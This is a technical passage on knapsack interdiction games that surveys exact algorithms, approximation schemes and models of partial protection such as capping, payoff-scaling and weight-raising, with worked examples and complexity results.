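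Difficulty depends on the budgets as well as the number of items. Caprara and colleagues prove that their method stops after two rounds if the attacker can carry everything left by any removal that uses up the defender's budget. The defender then only has to remove as much profit as possible, which is an ordinary knapsack problem. In their test set, the hard instances were those in which the attacker's capacity was at most four elevenths of the items' total weight.

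### Guessing where the attacker's knapsack fills up

Della Croce and Scatamacchia increased the number of items that could be handled from about 50 to 500 by finding useful lower bounds. Their method sorts the items by profit per unit of weight. If the fractional attacker has to split item s after the best removal, it packs every remaining item ahead of s whole. A 0-1 attacker can carry those items too, so their total profit is a lower bound on the attacker's gain. There are at most n candidates for s, and for each one an integer program finds the removal that minimizes this total while keeping s as the split item. The smallest of these totals is a lower bound for the whole problem, once the method has dealt separately with removals after which everything left fits in the knapsack.

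This bound can be weak. In the three-item instance, the sorted order is 3, 1, 2. If the defender removes item 3 and item 1 becomes the split item, nothing comes before it and the bound is 0, although the attacker can take item 1. Della Croce and Scatamacchia therefore add constraints for small changes near the split item, in which the attacker drops one or two items from just before it and adds one or two from just after. The idea comes from the best solvers for the ordinary knapsack problem, where the optimal load usually differs from the greedy one only in a few items whose ratios are close to the split item's.

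The extra constraints make the bound for the example exact. If item 1 is the split item, the attacker can take it alone and get a value of 4. If everything left fits in the knapsack, the defender has removed items 2 and 3, and the attacker again gets 4. If item 2 is the split item, the defender has removed item 1, and the attacker packs item 3 and gets 3. So no removal can keep the attacker's value below 3.

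The method solved each of the 50 instances of Caprara and colleagues in about a second at most, including the two that the earlier algorithm could not solve. A branch-and-cut method by Fischetti and colleagues had needed up to 85 seconds on the same set. Della Croce and Scatamacchia then generated 500 larger instances with 100 to 500 items and solved all of them, the slowest in 37.4 seconds. But in all these instances the profits and weights were drawn independently, which is also the easy case for the ordinary knapsack problem. In most applications, heavier or better-guarded targets are probably worth more.

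### Letting the players take turns

All of these methods leave most of the computation to a commercial integer programming solver. Weninger and Fukasawa's algorithm instead searches the removals directly and gets its lower bounds from a modified game. In the real game, the defender chooses the whole removal before the attacker chooses the whole load. In the modified game, the players go through the items in order of their ratio. For each item, the defender first decides whether to remove it, and if it remains, the attacker decides whether to take it. With n items, the modified game has 2n stages instead of two.

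The change helps the defender because the defender can see what the attacker has packed before deciding about later items, and the attacker must commit to each item without knowing what will be removed next. The value of the modified game is therefore a lower bound on the value of the real one.

Adding stages makes the problem easier to solve. In the real game, the attacker's position depends on exactly which items are gone. In the modified game, all that matters at item i is the budget b the defender has left and the room r left in the knapsack. If ω(i, b, r) is the profit the attacker can still collect from item i onwards, then

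ω(i, b, r) = min { ω(i+1, b − cᵢ, r), max { pᵢ + ω(i+1, b, r − wᵢ), ω(i+1, b, r) } }

The first term applies if the defender removes item i. The other two apply if the defender leaves it and the attacker takes or skips it. Neither player may choose an option that would make b or r negative. A computer can fill in the values from the last item back to the first, as in the ordinary knapsack problem.

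In the three-item instance, item 3 comes first. If the defender removes it, only 1 unit of budget is left, too little to remove item 1, and the attacker gets 4. If the defender leaves item 3 and the attacker takes it, nothing else fits and the attacker gets 3. If the defender leaves it and the attacker skips it, the defender removes item 1 and the attacker takes item 2, again for 3. The modified game has value 3, the same as the real one.

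The two values can differ. Suppose the capacity is 4 and there are three items: A (profit 3, weight 2), B (profit 5, weight 4) and C (profit 2, weight 2). The defender can remove B or C, but not both, and cannot remove A. In the real game, the attacker takes B if the defender removes C, or A and C if the defender removes B, and gets 5 either way. In the modified game, the defender first sees whether the attacker takes A. If the attacker takes A, the defender removes C and the attacker gets 3. If the attacker skips A, the defender removes B and the attacker gets at most 2. Weninger and Fukasawa constructed a family of instances in which the gap grows in proportion to the number of items, but they call it contrived. On 85 per cent of their test instances, the modified game led to an optimal removal for the real one.

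To close the remaining gap, the algorithm uses branch and bound. It decides whether to remove each item in turn, and abandons a partial decision as soon as a lower bound shows that it cannot lead to an improvement. After the algorithm has decided about the first i − 1 items, any division of the attacker's capacity between those items and the later ones gives a lower bound. The bound is the best load from the decided items within the first share, plus the modified game's value for the later items within the second. The full table of values would be enormous for large budgets and capacities, so Weninger and Fukasawa store a sparse version.

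They rewrote Della Croce and Scatamacchia's method in C++ for comparison and ran both methods on all the instances in the literature. Some of the results for instances with up to 500 items are below. These runs had a time limit of one hour, and the averages count an unfinished run as an hour.

| How profits relate to weights | Della Croce and Scatamacchia | Weninger and Fukasawa |
| --- | --- | --- |
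| Independent | 50 of 50, 3.7 s | 50 of 50, 0.6 s |
| Weakly correlated | 50 of 50, 13.5 s | 50 of 50, 0.4 s |
| Strongly correlated | 41 of 50, 690 s | 50 of 50, 0.5 s |
| Inversely strongly correlated | 38 of 50, 920 s | 50 of 50, 1.2 s |
| Equal (subset-sum) | 71 of 100, 1,061 s | 84 of 100, 585 s |

Weninger and Fukasawa (2025) report in the journal version that their method was faster on 99 per cent of the published instances and solved 53 of the 72 previously unsolved ones. In the preprint, they report that the algorithm was at least 64 times faster on a fifth of the instances. Its basic version takes fewer than 200 lines of code.

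Correlation between profit and weight hardly slows the new method unless the two are equal, as they are in subset-sum instances. The Σ2p-completeness proof also uses instances of this kind. Every item in them has the same profit-to-weight ratio, so sorting by ratio doesn't help. Weninger and Fukasawa leave open whether a fast algorithm for these instances exists.

### A scheme with guaranteed accuracy

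An exact solver has no guaranteed running time. The PTAS by Chen and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, was the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guaranteed approximation factor for knapsack interdiction in general.

A common way to approximate a packing problem is to try every choice of the few large items and treat the many small ones as divisible, since splitting a small item changes little. With two players, one can still try every choice the defender might make about large items, but the attacker may respond to each in exponentially many ways. Chen and colleagues show that only a few of those responses matter.

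Choose units in which the capacity is 1 and the attacker's gain under the best removal is about 1. Let δ = ε², and call an item large if its profit or its weight is above δ. The defender's options for these items are limited:

- If the defender left 1/δ items of large profit and small weight, the attacker could carry them all and gain more than 1. So an optimal removal leaves fewer than 1/δ of them, and the algorithm can try every possibility.
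- The attacker can carry at most 1/δ items of large weight. If each has a profit below δ², they add at most δ in total, so the defender can ignore them.
- For the other heavy items, rounding the profits leaves only a limited number of different values. Among items of equal profit the attacker prefers the lightest, so it is enough to guess which 1/δ items of each value are the lightest ones left.

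Once the defender's choice of large items is fixed, we can divide the attacker's possible profit from large items into bands of width ε. Within each band, the attacker can use the lightest set, because it leaves the most room for small items and loses at most ε in profit. There are about 1/ε bands, so the attacker has only about 1/ε "dominant choices", however many large items remain.

The small items fill whatever room each dominant choice leaves. If the attacker may split them, Dantzig's greedy rule gives the best filling, and the algorithm needs to guess only the critical item for each dominant choice. With the critical items fixed, the attacker's profit is linear in x, so a linear program can find the best removal if the defender may also remove parts of small items. Because the program has few constraints, a basic optimal solution partially removes only about 3/ε small items. The algorithm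 cancels these partial removals. Each cancellation raises the attacker's profit by at most δ = ε², so together they raise it by at most about 3ε.

The guesses make the algorithm too slow to use. Weninger calculated that its running time is n raised to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an accuracy of 10 per cent, that power is about 10,000, and he did not try to run the algorithm.

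### Putting a price on capacity

Weninger accepts an approximation factor of 2 + ε to get an algorithm that runs in milliseconds. He starts from the same relaxation as Caprara and colleagues, in which the attacker can take fractions of items, but solves it without an integer programming solver. He first discards every item that weighs more than C, since the attacker could never take it.

Suppose the attacker has to rent capacity at a price α per unit, may rent as much as they like, and receives αC in advance. Any load that fits in the real knapsack costs at most αC in rent, so the attacker is at least as well off as before. In symbols, if w·y ≤ C then

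p·y ≤ p·y + α(C − w·y) = αC + Σ (pᵢ − αwᵢ) yᵢ

Without a capacity limit the items no longer compete for space. The attacker takes every remaining item whose profit exceeds its rent and leaves the others. Call the excess max(0, pᵢ − αwᵢ) the item's surplus. Then for every price α ≥ 0,

F(x) ≤ αC + Σ (1 − xᵢ) max(0, pᵢ − αwᵢ)

At the right price, this is an equality. That price is α, the profit per unit of weight of the item that the fractional attacker splits after removal x. Items with a better ratio have a positive surplus, and the fractional attacker takes them whole. Items with a worse ratio have no surplus, and the attacker leaves them. The split item's surplus is 0, so it makes no difference how much of it the attacker takes. The fractional load fills the knapsack, so the rent is exactly αC. If all the remaining items fit in the knapsack whole, the right price is 0.

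F(x) is therefore the smallest value of the right-hand side over all prices. The defender wants the removal that minimises F(x), so the problem is now to minimise over x and α together. In the original problem the defender minimises and the attacker maximises, and the order of those two steps cannot change. Pricing has replaced the attacker's maximisation with a second minimisation, and two minimisations can go in either order. So fix the price first and look for the best removal at that price:

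g(α) = αC + (total surplus of all items) − (largest surplus the defender can remove within B)

The last term is an ordinary 0-1 knapsack problem. The defender chooses removals that fit within the budget B, with the removal costs as weights and the surpluses as profits. The table method solves this problem in about n·B steps.

There are infinitely many prices, but only n + 1 of them need checking. Whatever the defender removes, the right price is either 0 or the ratio pᵢ/wᵢ of some item. So the algorithm solves one knapsack problem for each of these values and keeps the removal with the lowest g(α). The three-item instance has only three different prices, because items 1 and 2 have the same ratio:

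| Price α | αC | Surplus of items 1, 2, 3 | Best removal | Surplus left | g(α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3/2 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | any | 0 | 6 |

At a price of 0, the defender acts as if the attacker could carry everything, and removes as much profit as possible. At a price of 1, only item 3 has a surplus, because only it yields more than 1 unit of profit per unit of weight. The lowest value is 4, which matches the relaxation above.

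A removal x and a price α also give a short proof that the attacker gets no more than a stated amount, because anyone can put them into the formula and check the bound with a few sums. The question of whether the defender can hold a fractional attacker to at most t is therefore in NP, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the same question for a 0-1 attacker.

### What the fractional attacker costs the defender

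The fractional value is at most twice the 0-1 value once every item fits into the knapsack by itself. Let x′ be the removal that minimises F and x* the one that minimises K. Then

K(x′) ≤ F(x′) ≤ F(x*) ≤ 2K(x*)

The first step holds because a fractional attacker does at least as well as a 0-1 attacker, the second because x′ is the best removal against a fractional attacker, and the third because of the factor of 2. So planning against a fractional attacker at most doubles the damage.

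Weninger gives an example in which the algorithm lets the attacker take almost twice as much as the best removal would, with the ratio approaching 2 as M grows. For any whole number M of at least 3, the capacity is 2M and the budget is 2. Item 1 has profit 2M − 1, weight 2M and removal cost 2. Items 2 and 3 each have profit and weight M + 1 and removal cost 1. If the defender removes item 1, the attacker can carry only one of the other two, since together they weigh 2M + 2, and gets M + 1. A fractional attacker would take nearly all of both and get 2M. Removing items 2 and 3 instead leaves 2M − 1, which is better against a fractional attacker, so the algorithm removes those. With M = 100, the attacker then gets 199, compared with 101 under the best removal.

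The example works only if the knapsack holds a single item. Weninger also proves that the lowest value of F exceeds the lowest value of K by at most the profit of the most valuable item left after an optimal removal. If the attacker carries 50 items of similar value, that profit is about 2 per cent of the total. The defender also tends to remove the valuable items, which reduces the gap further.

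### Making it polynomial

The table method takes time proportional to the budget B, so the algorithm so far is only pseudopolynomial. The usual remedy, rounding the profits as in the FPTAS for the ordinary knapsack problem, does not carry over directly, because the size of the rounding step is ε/n times the largest profit. Suppose there are 100 items, one worth a million and the rest worth about 50 each. With ε = 0.1, the rounding step is 1,000. This is harmless if the million-valued item is packed, but here the defender removes it, and the remaining items all round to the same value.

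The rounding step has to suit the size of the attacker's final value, which the algorithm is still trying to find, so Weninger guesses that value. For a guess z, he rounds each surplus up to a multiple of εz/n, so the total error over n items is at most εz. The table now has a row for each item and a column for each possible total of rounded surplus left to the attacker, and each cell holds the lowest removal cost that achieves that total. Totals that would push the bound above (1 + ε)z can be ignored, which leaves only about n/ε columns.

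The algorithm accepts a guess z if the table contains a removal within the budget whose bound is at most (1 + ε)z. It accepts every z at or above the true fractional value, because the rounding error is then small enough, and it rejects every z that is too low by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The guesses are powers of 1 + ε, and a binary search finds the smallest one that the algorithm accepts. The resulting removal is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the best against a fractional attacker. Starting with a slightly smaller ε reduces this factor to 1 + ε/2, and multiplying by the gap of 2 gives a factor of 2 + ε against a 0-1 attacker.

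Each table has about n²/ε cells, and there are n + 1 prices, so the running time is proportional to n³/ε times a small logarithmic factor from the binary search. Unlike in the PTAS, ε does not appear in the exponent. More computing time cannot remove the factor of 2, because it comes from the fractional attacker.

In 2026, Sun and Li claimed a factor of 3 + ε with an algorithm that needs only about n² steps. Weninger argues that their algorithm "appears to be incomplete as written". As he reads it, the algorithm lets both players split items, solves that easier problem, and then cancels the one partial removal. His counterexample has two items of weight 1, a capacity of 1 and a removal budget of M + 1. Item 1 has profit M and removal cost M + 1, and item 2 has profit 1 and removal cost 1. The best whole removal is item 1, which leaves the attacker a profit of 1. If partial removals are possible,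 the defender does slightly better by removing all of item 2 and most of item 1. Cancelling the partial removal restores item 1, and the attacker gets M. Since M can be any number above 1, an algorithm that works this way has no constant guarantee.

### How close it gets in practice

Weninger wrote the algorithm in about 250 lines of Rust and compared it with his and Fukasawa's exact solver on the standard benchmark instances, which have 10 to 500 items. He left out 16 instances that the exact solver could not finish in an hour and 50 trivial ones in which the defender can reduce the attacker's gain to 0. The results for the other 1,274 follow, with average times and speed-ups given as geometric means.

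| ε | Optimal removal found | Average excess damage | Average time | Speed-up over exact solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35.4% | 1.2% | 1.5 ms | 36 times |
| 1 | 67.7% | 0.4% | 2.5 ms | 22 times |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 0.4% | 8.4 ms | 6.5 times |
| 0.01 | 89.7% | 0.4% | 57 ms | about equal |

With ε = 1 the algorithm guarantees only a factor of 3, but on average its removal let the attacker take 0.4 per cent more than the best removal would have. The algorithm was also faster than the exact solver on every instance, although it ran on one thread and the exact solver on 16. The worst result for any ε up to 10 was a factor of 1.5, on a single instance. A smaller ε did not improve that result, so the error comes from modelling the attacker as fractional, not from the rounding. Without the ten worst instances, the factor never exceeded 1.2.

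For most of these instances a defender has little reason to accept an approximation, since the exact solver takes 55 milliseconds on average. But of the 100 subset-sum instances in the benchmark, two took the exact solver several minutes and 16 were still running after an hour. With ε = 1 the approximation took at most 7 milliseconds on each instance and came within 0.3 per cent of the optimum, or of the exact solver's lower bound where the optimum is unknown. With ε = 0.1 it took at most 31 milliseconds and found an optimal removal in all 84 instances that the exact solver finished.

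The closeness is probably due as much to the instances as to the algorithm. When every profit equals its weight, a fractional attacker gets exactly C whenever the items left weigh at least C, so the relaxation gives all such removals the same value. But a 0-1 attacker with many items to choose from can usually fill the knapsack almost completely too, so the choice of removal barely affects the damage, and the exact solver uses its hour to resolve differences of a fraction of a per cent.

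## What can it mean to protect an item partly?

So far the defender has either removed an item or left it alone, but much real protection comes in degrees. A warehouse can move part of its stock to a vault, a guard can watch a door for half the night, and a safe can have thicker walls. To model this, we can let x take any value between 0 and 1. Several formulas agree when x is 0 or 1 but disagree in between, and each defines a different problem, so the modeller has to decide how half a unit of protection affects the attacker.

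Item 1 of the three-item instance, with profit 4 and weight 4, shows three possibilities:

| Kind of protection | Change to the model | What item 1 offers the attacker | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capping, x = ½ | y ≤ 1 − x | up to 2 profit, for 2 units of capacity | half the stock is in a vault |
| Payoff-scaling, x = ½ | profit falls to p(1 − x) | 2 profit, for 4 units of capacity | the owner later recovers half the loot |
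| Weight-raising, x = 2 | weight rises to w + x | 4 profit, for 6 units of capacity | the safe takes longer to open |

Capping and payoff-scaling are interchangeable when items are removed whole. Caprara and colleagues use this to rewrite their relaxed problem, moving the defender's variables from the attacker's constraints into the profits, though this made little difference to their computing times. The two methods are not interchangeable for partial protection, because a scaled item still uses its full weight. Suppose the defender protects half of item 1 and all of item 3, which costs 2. Under capping, an attacker who may take fractions of items can take item 2 and a quarter of item 1, for a profit of 3 + 1 = 4. Under payoff-scaling, this load weighs the same, but the quarter of item 1 is worth only ½, so the attacker gets 3½.

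### Capping when the attacker can split items

Carvalho, Lodi and Marcotte (2018), in *A polynomial algorithm for a continuous bilevel knapsack problem*, studied capping with fractions on both sides: the defender may protect part of an item and the attacker may take part of what is left. (Buchheim and Henke (2019), in *The bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain follower's objective*, use nearly the same name for a different problem, in which the leader controls only the capacity.)

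The fractional attacker's profit after defence x, F(x), is concave, which means that between any two points its graph never dips below the straight line joining them. Against a defence halfway between two others, the attacker can carry the load halfway between its best loads against those two. This load fits in the knapsack because its weight is the average of two weights that are both within C, and it respects the caps because they are averages too. So the attacker gets at least the average of the two original profits. The same argument works for any other mixture of two defences.

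Mixing two defences is therefore never better than using the better of the two. Every affordable defence is a mixture of corners of the budget set, so some corner must be optimal. At a corner, at most one item has partial protection. If two did, the defender could shift a little money from the first to the second, or the same amount the other way. The current defence would lie halfway between those two alternatives, so it would not be a corner. So even a defender who can divide protection as finely as they like should finish protecting one item before starting on the next.

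In the three-item instance, the prices of the previous section give F(x) as the smallest of three expressions:

- 10 − 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 3x₃, from a price of 0
- 5 − x₃, from a price of 1
- 6, from a price of 3/2

With a budget of 2, the defender cannot make the first expression smaller than the second, so F(x) is 5 − x₃ for every defence within the budget. The best defence protects item 3 completely, which uses 1 unit of the budget and limits the attacker to 4. The other unit cannot reduce this further, so the value is 4, the same as for whole removals against the same attacker.

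Partial protection does help if the budget is 3. The best whole removals leave one item worth 3, while a defender who may divide protection can cover items 2 and 3 and half of item 1, which leaves a value of 2.

The continuous problem also gives no bound on the original one. With a budget of 2, its value is 4, above the original 3. With a budget of 3, its value is 2, below the original 3. In an ordinary integer program, dropping the whole-number requirement can only improve the result, but here it gives new options to two players with opposite aims, and either may gain more. Caprara and colleagues also warn that a continuous solution may not solve the original problem even if it consists of whole numbers. Removing items 2 and 3 with a budget of 2, the misleading first guess in the previous section, is an example.

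### Finding the best capped defence

A two-player problem can be hard even when fractions are allowed. Minimising a concave function can require comparing an enormous number of corners of the feasible region, and bilevel linear programs are NP-hard in general even when every variable is continuous. Capping avoids this difficulty because the attacker has only one capacity constraint, and so there is only one dual variable to guess.

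At a fixed price α, the defender again removes as much surplus as the budget allows. Since items are now divisible, this is a fractional knapsack problem, which Dantzig's rule solves. The defender protects items in descending order of surplus per unit of removal cost and spends whatever remains on part of the next one. The calculation below is for the three-item instance with a budget of 3.

| Price α | Surplus of items 1, 2, 3 | Best protection | αC plus surplus left |
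| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4, 3, 3 | items 2 and 3, half of item 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | item 3 | 4 |
| 3/2 | 0, 0, 0 | any | 6 |

There are n + 1 prices to try. Solving the fractional knapsack for each price takes time proportional to n, because an algorithm can find where the budget runs out without sorting all the items. The total time is therefore proportional to n². Weninger points out that this matches the running time of the algorithm by Carvalho and colleagues, which guesses the item that the attacker splits. Guessing that item is equivalent to guessing the price, because the right price is the item's ratio of profit to weight.

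According to Chen and colleagues, this algorithm was the first to solve the problem in polynomial time, and Fischer and Woeginger found a faster one. The faster algorithm, published in 2020, takes about n log n steps, roughly as many as sorting the items. For 100,000 items, that is under two million steps instead of ten billion, ignoring constant factors.

The approach also works when the attacker has several capacity constraints. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and Weninger shows that with t constraints, about nᵗ combinations of multipliers are enough. He uses this for whole removals, but the combinations do not depend on the defence, so they also work for partial protection. With two constraints, the running time grows roughly as n³.

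### Capping when the attacker takes whole items

Suppose the cap y ≤ 1 − x still applies, but the attacker can take an item only as a whole, so y must be 0 or 1. If the defender protects 1 per cent of an item, y can be at most 0.99, so it must be 0 and the attacker cannot take the item. Protecting 1 per cent of each of the three items uses 0.04 units of the defender's budget and leaves the attacker with nothing. The value of the instance is therefore 0, and the same is true of any instance with any positive budget.

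*A parametric integer programming algorithm for bilevel mixed integer programs* (2009), by Köppe, Queyranne and Ryan, uses the general fact behind this: when a follower's variables and their coefficients are whole numbers, only the rounded-down limits on those variables matter. Rounding down 1 − x gives 1 if x is 0, and 0 for any larger x up to full protection.

This makes little sense as a model of defence. A thief who finds 99 per cent of the stock on the shelves will take it, but the attacker in this formulation cannot, because the cap puts part of the item out of reach and the attacker must take all of an item or none of it. A guard who watches a door for one minute a night therefore protects it as well as one who never leaves, and a defender with a thousandth of the budget does as well as a rich one. The formulation also replaces a Σ2p-complete problem with a trivial one that does not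 help to solve the original exactly. It gives a valid lower bound on the original problem, but the bound is always 0.

One possible repair is to let the attacker take everything that remains of an item, so that its profit and weight both shrink by the protected share. But partial protection can then help the attacker by splitting an item that the attacker could not split. If the defender protects half of item 1, the remainder has profit 2 and weight 2, and now fits beside item 3. The attacker gets 5, compared with 4 without protection.

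### Raising the attacker's costs

Raising an item's weight leaves it available at its full profit, but taking it uses more of the attacker's capacity. The attacker's constraint becomes (w + x)·y ≤ C, where x is the extra weight and can exceed 1.

Suppose there are two items, each with profit 1 and weight 3, and the capacity is 6. Without protection, the attacker takes both. If the defender adds any weight to either item, the pair no longer fits and the attacker's gain drops from 2 to 1. To reduce the gain to 0, the defender must make each item weigh more than 6, which takes far more extra weight, over 6 units in total. The table shows the attacker's gain when the defender divides the extra weight equally.

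| Total extra weight | All-or-nothing attacker | Fractional attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.997 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.01 | 0 | 0.999 |

The fractional attacker's gain falls smoothly, as 12/(6 + b) for b units of extra weight. The all-or-nothing attacker's gain falls in jumps, with long stretches between them where more protection doesn't reduce it.

The same happens in the three-item instance. Item 1 exactly fills the knapsack, so any extra weight makes it too heavy to fit and lowers the attacker's gain from 4 to 3. To lower the gain below 3, the defender must also make items 2 and 3 too heavy, which takes more than 3 further units.

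A defence that relies on a jump is fragile. Adding 0.01 to one of the pair halves the damage if the attacker's capacity is exactly 6, but does nothing if it is 6.1. A defender who is unsure of the capacity has to add more to allow for error, so a very small addition is no longer enough.

### When there is no best defence

If the defender has a fixed budget and places no value on leftover money, a best defence always exists. The attacker's gain is the total profit of some set of items, so it can take only finitely many values, and one of the values the defender can achieve must be the lowest.

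That changes once protection has a price. Suppose each unit of extra weight costs ½, and the defender minimises the attacker's gain plus the money spent. In the two-item example, spending nothing gives a total of 2, adding 0.1 units of weight gives 1.05, and adding 0.01 gives 1.005. The total can get as close to 1 as the defender likes but never reaches it, so 1 is the infimum of the problem but is not attained. This happens because a load that weighs exactly C still fits. The defender has to push the weight above C, and there is no smallest amount by which to exceed it.

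Vicente, Savard and Judice (1996) examined how the existence of an optimum in a bilevel program depends on which variables are discrete. If both players choose among finitely many whole-number options, an optimum exists whenever the problem has any feasible solution. Existence is harder to guarantee when the leader's variables are continuous and the follower's are whole numbers, as they are in weight-raising. Dempe and Richter (2000) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimum to exist in the bilevel knapsack problem where the leader sets the capacity.

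Köppe and colleagues give an example with one variable on each side. The leader picks a number z between 0 and 1, the follower replies with the smallest whole number x that is at least z, and the leader minimises z − x. Any z just above 0 makes x equal 1 and gives a value near −1, but z = 0 gives 0, so no choice attains the infimum of −1. Their algorithm determines whether an optimum exists and finds one if it does. Otherwise it finds a solution within a factor 1 + ε of the infimum. It runs in polynomial time when the number of the follower's variables is fixed, however many the leader has. Earlier branch-and-bound methods could not determine whether the infimum was attainable.

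The algorithm assumes that the leader's variables only shift the limits in the follower's constraints, as capping does. It does not directly cover weight-raising, where the defender's x multiplies the attacker's y. The guarantee would not help much with knapsacks anyway, because the follower has one variable for every item.

The missing optimum matters little to a practical defender. Adding 0.01 units of weight brings the defender within half a per cent of the infimum, and if protection comes only in whole units, there is always an optimal number to buy. The problem matters more to software developers, because a solver built to assume that an optimum exists may keep searching when there is none.

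### Concentrating or spreading

Capping favours finishing one item before starting the next, while weight-raising can favour spreading protection over several items. Thakoor, Kannan and Prasanna (2025), in *Adversarial Knapsack for Sequential Competitive Resource Allocation*, study a defender who sets the attacker's weights, subject to a limit on their total. This is weight-raising with items that initially weigh nothing. They present it as a sequential relative of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders simultaneously divide their troops among battlefields.

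Against a fractional attacker, the best rule is to make each item's weight proportional to its profit. The attacker's gain is the capacity multiplied by the average profit per unit of weight of what they take. Since they take the items with the highest profit per unit of weight first, this average is at least the average over all items, which is the total profit divided by the total weight. The defender cannot change the overall average, but can limit the attacker to it by making the ratio of profit to weight the same for every item.

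The three items weigh 9 in total. If the defender could redistribute that weight in proportion to profit, the items would weigh 3.6, 2.7 and 2.7. A fractional attacker with capacity 4 would then get 4 × 10/9, or about 4.44, instead of 5.

The proportional rule can fail against an all-or-nothing attacker. At a weight of 3.6, item 1 still fits and the attacker gets 4. Weights of 4.2, 2.4 and 2.4 are better. Item 1 no longer fits, the other two don't fit together, and the attacker gets 3. (No weights can do better, because one of the three items must weigh 3 or less.)

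The defender can benefit from a jump without making any single item too heavy to take. Thakoor and colleagues give an example with three items worth 10 and three worth 3, a total weight of 390 to distribute among them, and an attacker with a capacity of 235. If weights are proportional to value, they are 100 and 30, and the attacker takes two items worth 10 and one worth 3, for a total of 23. If the defender instead sets the weights to 120 and 10, two of the items worth 10 weigh 240 and no longer fit. The attacker then takes one of them and all three items worth 3, for a total of 19.

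When protection must be assigned in whole units, no rounding rule that ignores the attacker's capacity can always give the best weights, even against a fractional attacker. For example, with two items worth 14 and 26 and a total weight of 4, the proportional weights are 1.4 and 2.6, which round to 1 and 3. Those are the best whole weights if the attacker's capacity is 2. If the capacity is 1, weights of 2 and 2 are better, because they hold the attacker to 13 instead of 14. With n items and a capacity of C units, having to use whole units multiplies the attacker's best gain by at most 1 + (n − 1)/C. For 10 items and a capacity of 100, that is an increase of at most 9 per cent.

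### How hard is weight-raising?

No published result appears to settle the complexity of weight-raising in general. *On a Stackelberg Subset Sum Game* sounds close, and this 2018 study does show that setting item weights is NP-hard in general, but its leader earns money when the follower takes the altered items and so has no wish to keep the follower away from them. Ghatkar et al. (2023), in *Solution techniques for bi level knapsack problems*, treat a bilevel knapsack in which the leader's continuous variables combine non-linearly with the follower's. They prove that their problem always has a solution, and that it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. (coNP is the mirror image of NP: it contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof.)

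The nearest result is again from Thakoor and colleagues, who prove that choosing weights against an all-or-nothing attacker is NP-hard. They start from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. Each number becomes an item's profit. The defender may distribute a total weight equal to the sum of the list, and the attacker's capacity is half of that. Whatever weights the defender chooses, at least one group of the best split fits within the attacker's capacity, so the attacker gets at least the smaller of the two sums. If the defender sets every item's weight equal to its profit, the attacker gets exactly the smaller sum. Computing the value of the game would therefore show how evenly the list can be split.

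They also note that the defender's question lies in Σ2p when weights are whole numbers. If the extra weight can be any amount, the question is in the lower class coNP. To hold the attacker to t, the defender has to make every load worth more than t too heavy. Each of these loads gives one linear inequality in x, and there may be exponentially many of them. But Helly's theorem implies that if a finite list of linear inequalities in n variables has no common solution, then some n + 1 of them have none. So whenever the defender cannot succeed, a list of at most n + 1 inequalities with no common solution is a short proof of this, and a linear program can check it quickly.

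In the two-item example, suppose the defender has 6 units of extra weight and wants to leave the attacker nothing. Blocking item 1 takes x₁ > 3 and blocking item 2 takes x₂ > 3, so blocking both takes x₁ + x₂ > 6. The budget requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, so the defender can't block both.

The number-splitting reduction also works for continuous weights. The defender can hold the attacker below half the sum exactly when the list has no even split, and deciding that is coNP-hard. With continuous amounts the question is therefore coNP-complete, one level below whole-item interdiction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The argument for membership in coNP fails when protection comes in whole units, because whole-number points do not form a convex set and n + 1 inequalities may no longer be enough to show that the full set has no solution.

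## When does continuous protection make the defender's problem easier?

Payoff-scaling protection makes the defender's problem much easier than whole removal, even against an attacker who can only take whole items. Under payoff-scaling, item i yields pᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and keeps its full weight. The attacker's best gain after defence x is

G(x) = max { Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)yᵢ : y ∈ {0,1}ⁿ, w·y ≤ C }

and the defender minimises G(x) over all x between 0 and 1 with c·x ≤ B. The loads that fit in the knapsack are the same for every x. Under capping and weight-raising the defence changes which loads the attacker can take, and the argument below does not apply.

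### Why the attacker's best gain is convex

A function is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. If the attacker's gain from each fixed action is convex in x, then the best gain over all actions is also convex in x.

To prove this, take two defences x and x′, and let y be the attacker's best action against the defence halfway between them. The gain from y is convex in the defence, so against the halfway defence it is at most the average of the gains from y against x and x′. Those two gains are at most G(x) and G(x′), because the attacker's best action against each defence does at least as well as y. So the attacker's best gain against the halfway defence is at most the average of G(x) and G(x′). The same argument works for any other mixture of two defences.

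Under payoff-scaling, the gain from a fixed load is linear in x, and therefore convex. The proof uses no property of the set of actions, so it holds whether the attacker takes whole items or fractions, and whether or not some pairs of items are incompatible.

Capping has the opposite effect against a fractional attacker, making the attacker's best gain concave. When the gain is convex, a mixture of two defences is never worse than the worse of the two and may be better than both, so spreading protection can help the defender. Convexity also makes an optimal defence easier to find, because any defence that no small change can improve is optimal.

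Not every kind of partial protection has convex gains. Suppose two generators back each other up, and the attacker gains 8 by destroying both and nothing by destroying one. If the attack on generator i fails independently with probability xᵢ, the attacker gains 8(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) on average by attacking both. With one unit of protection to divide, an even split leaves the attacker an average gain of 2, while fully protecting either generator leaves no gain. Diminishing returns to protection do not make gains non-convex. For example, if each further unit of protection halves an item's yield, the gain from every load is convex.

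### One constraint for each load

Because the gain from each load is linear in x, the defender's problem is a linear program:

minimise v subject to v ≥ Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)yᵢ for every load y that fits, c·x ≤ B, and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1

This is the earlier integer program for whole removal, with fractional values allowed. The best payoff-scaling defence therefore never leaves the attacker with more than the best whole removal does.

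The program may have nearly 2ⁿ constraints, but we can check them all for a given x and v by solving the attacker's knapsack problem once, with profits pᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and the original weights. If the best load is worth at most v, every constraint holds; otherwise, x and v violate the constraint for that load.

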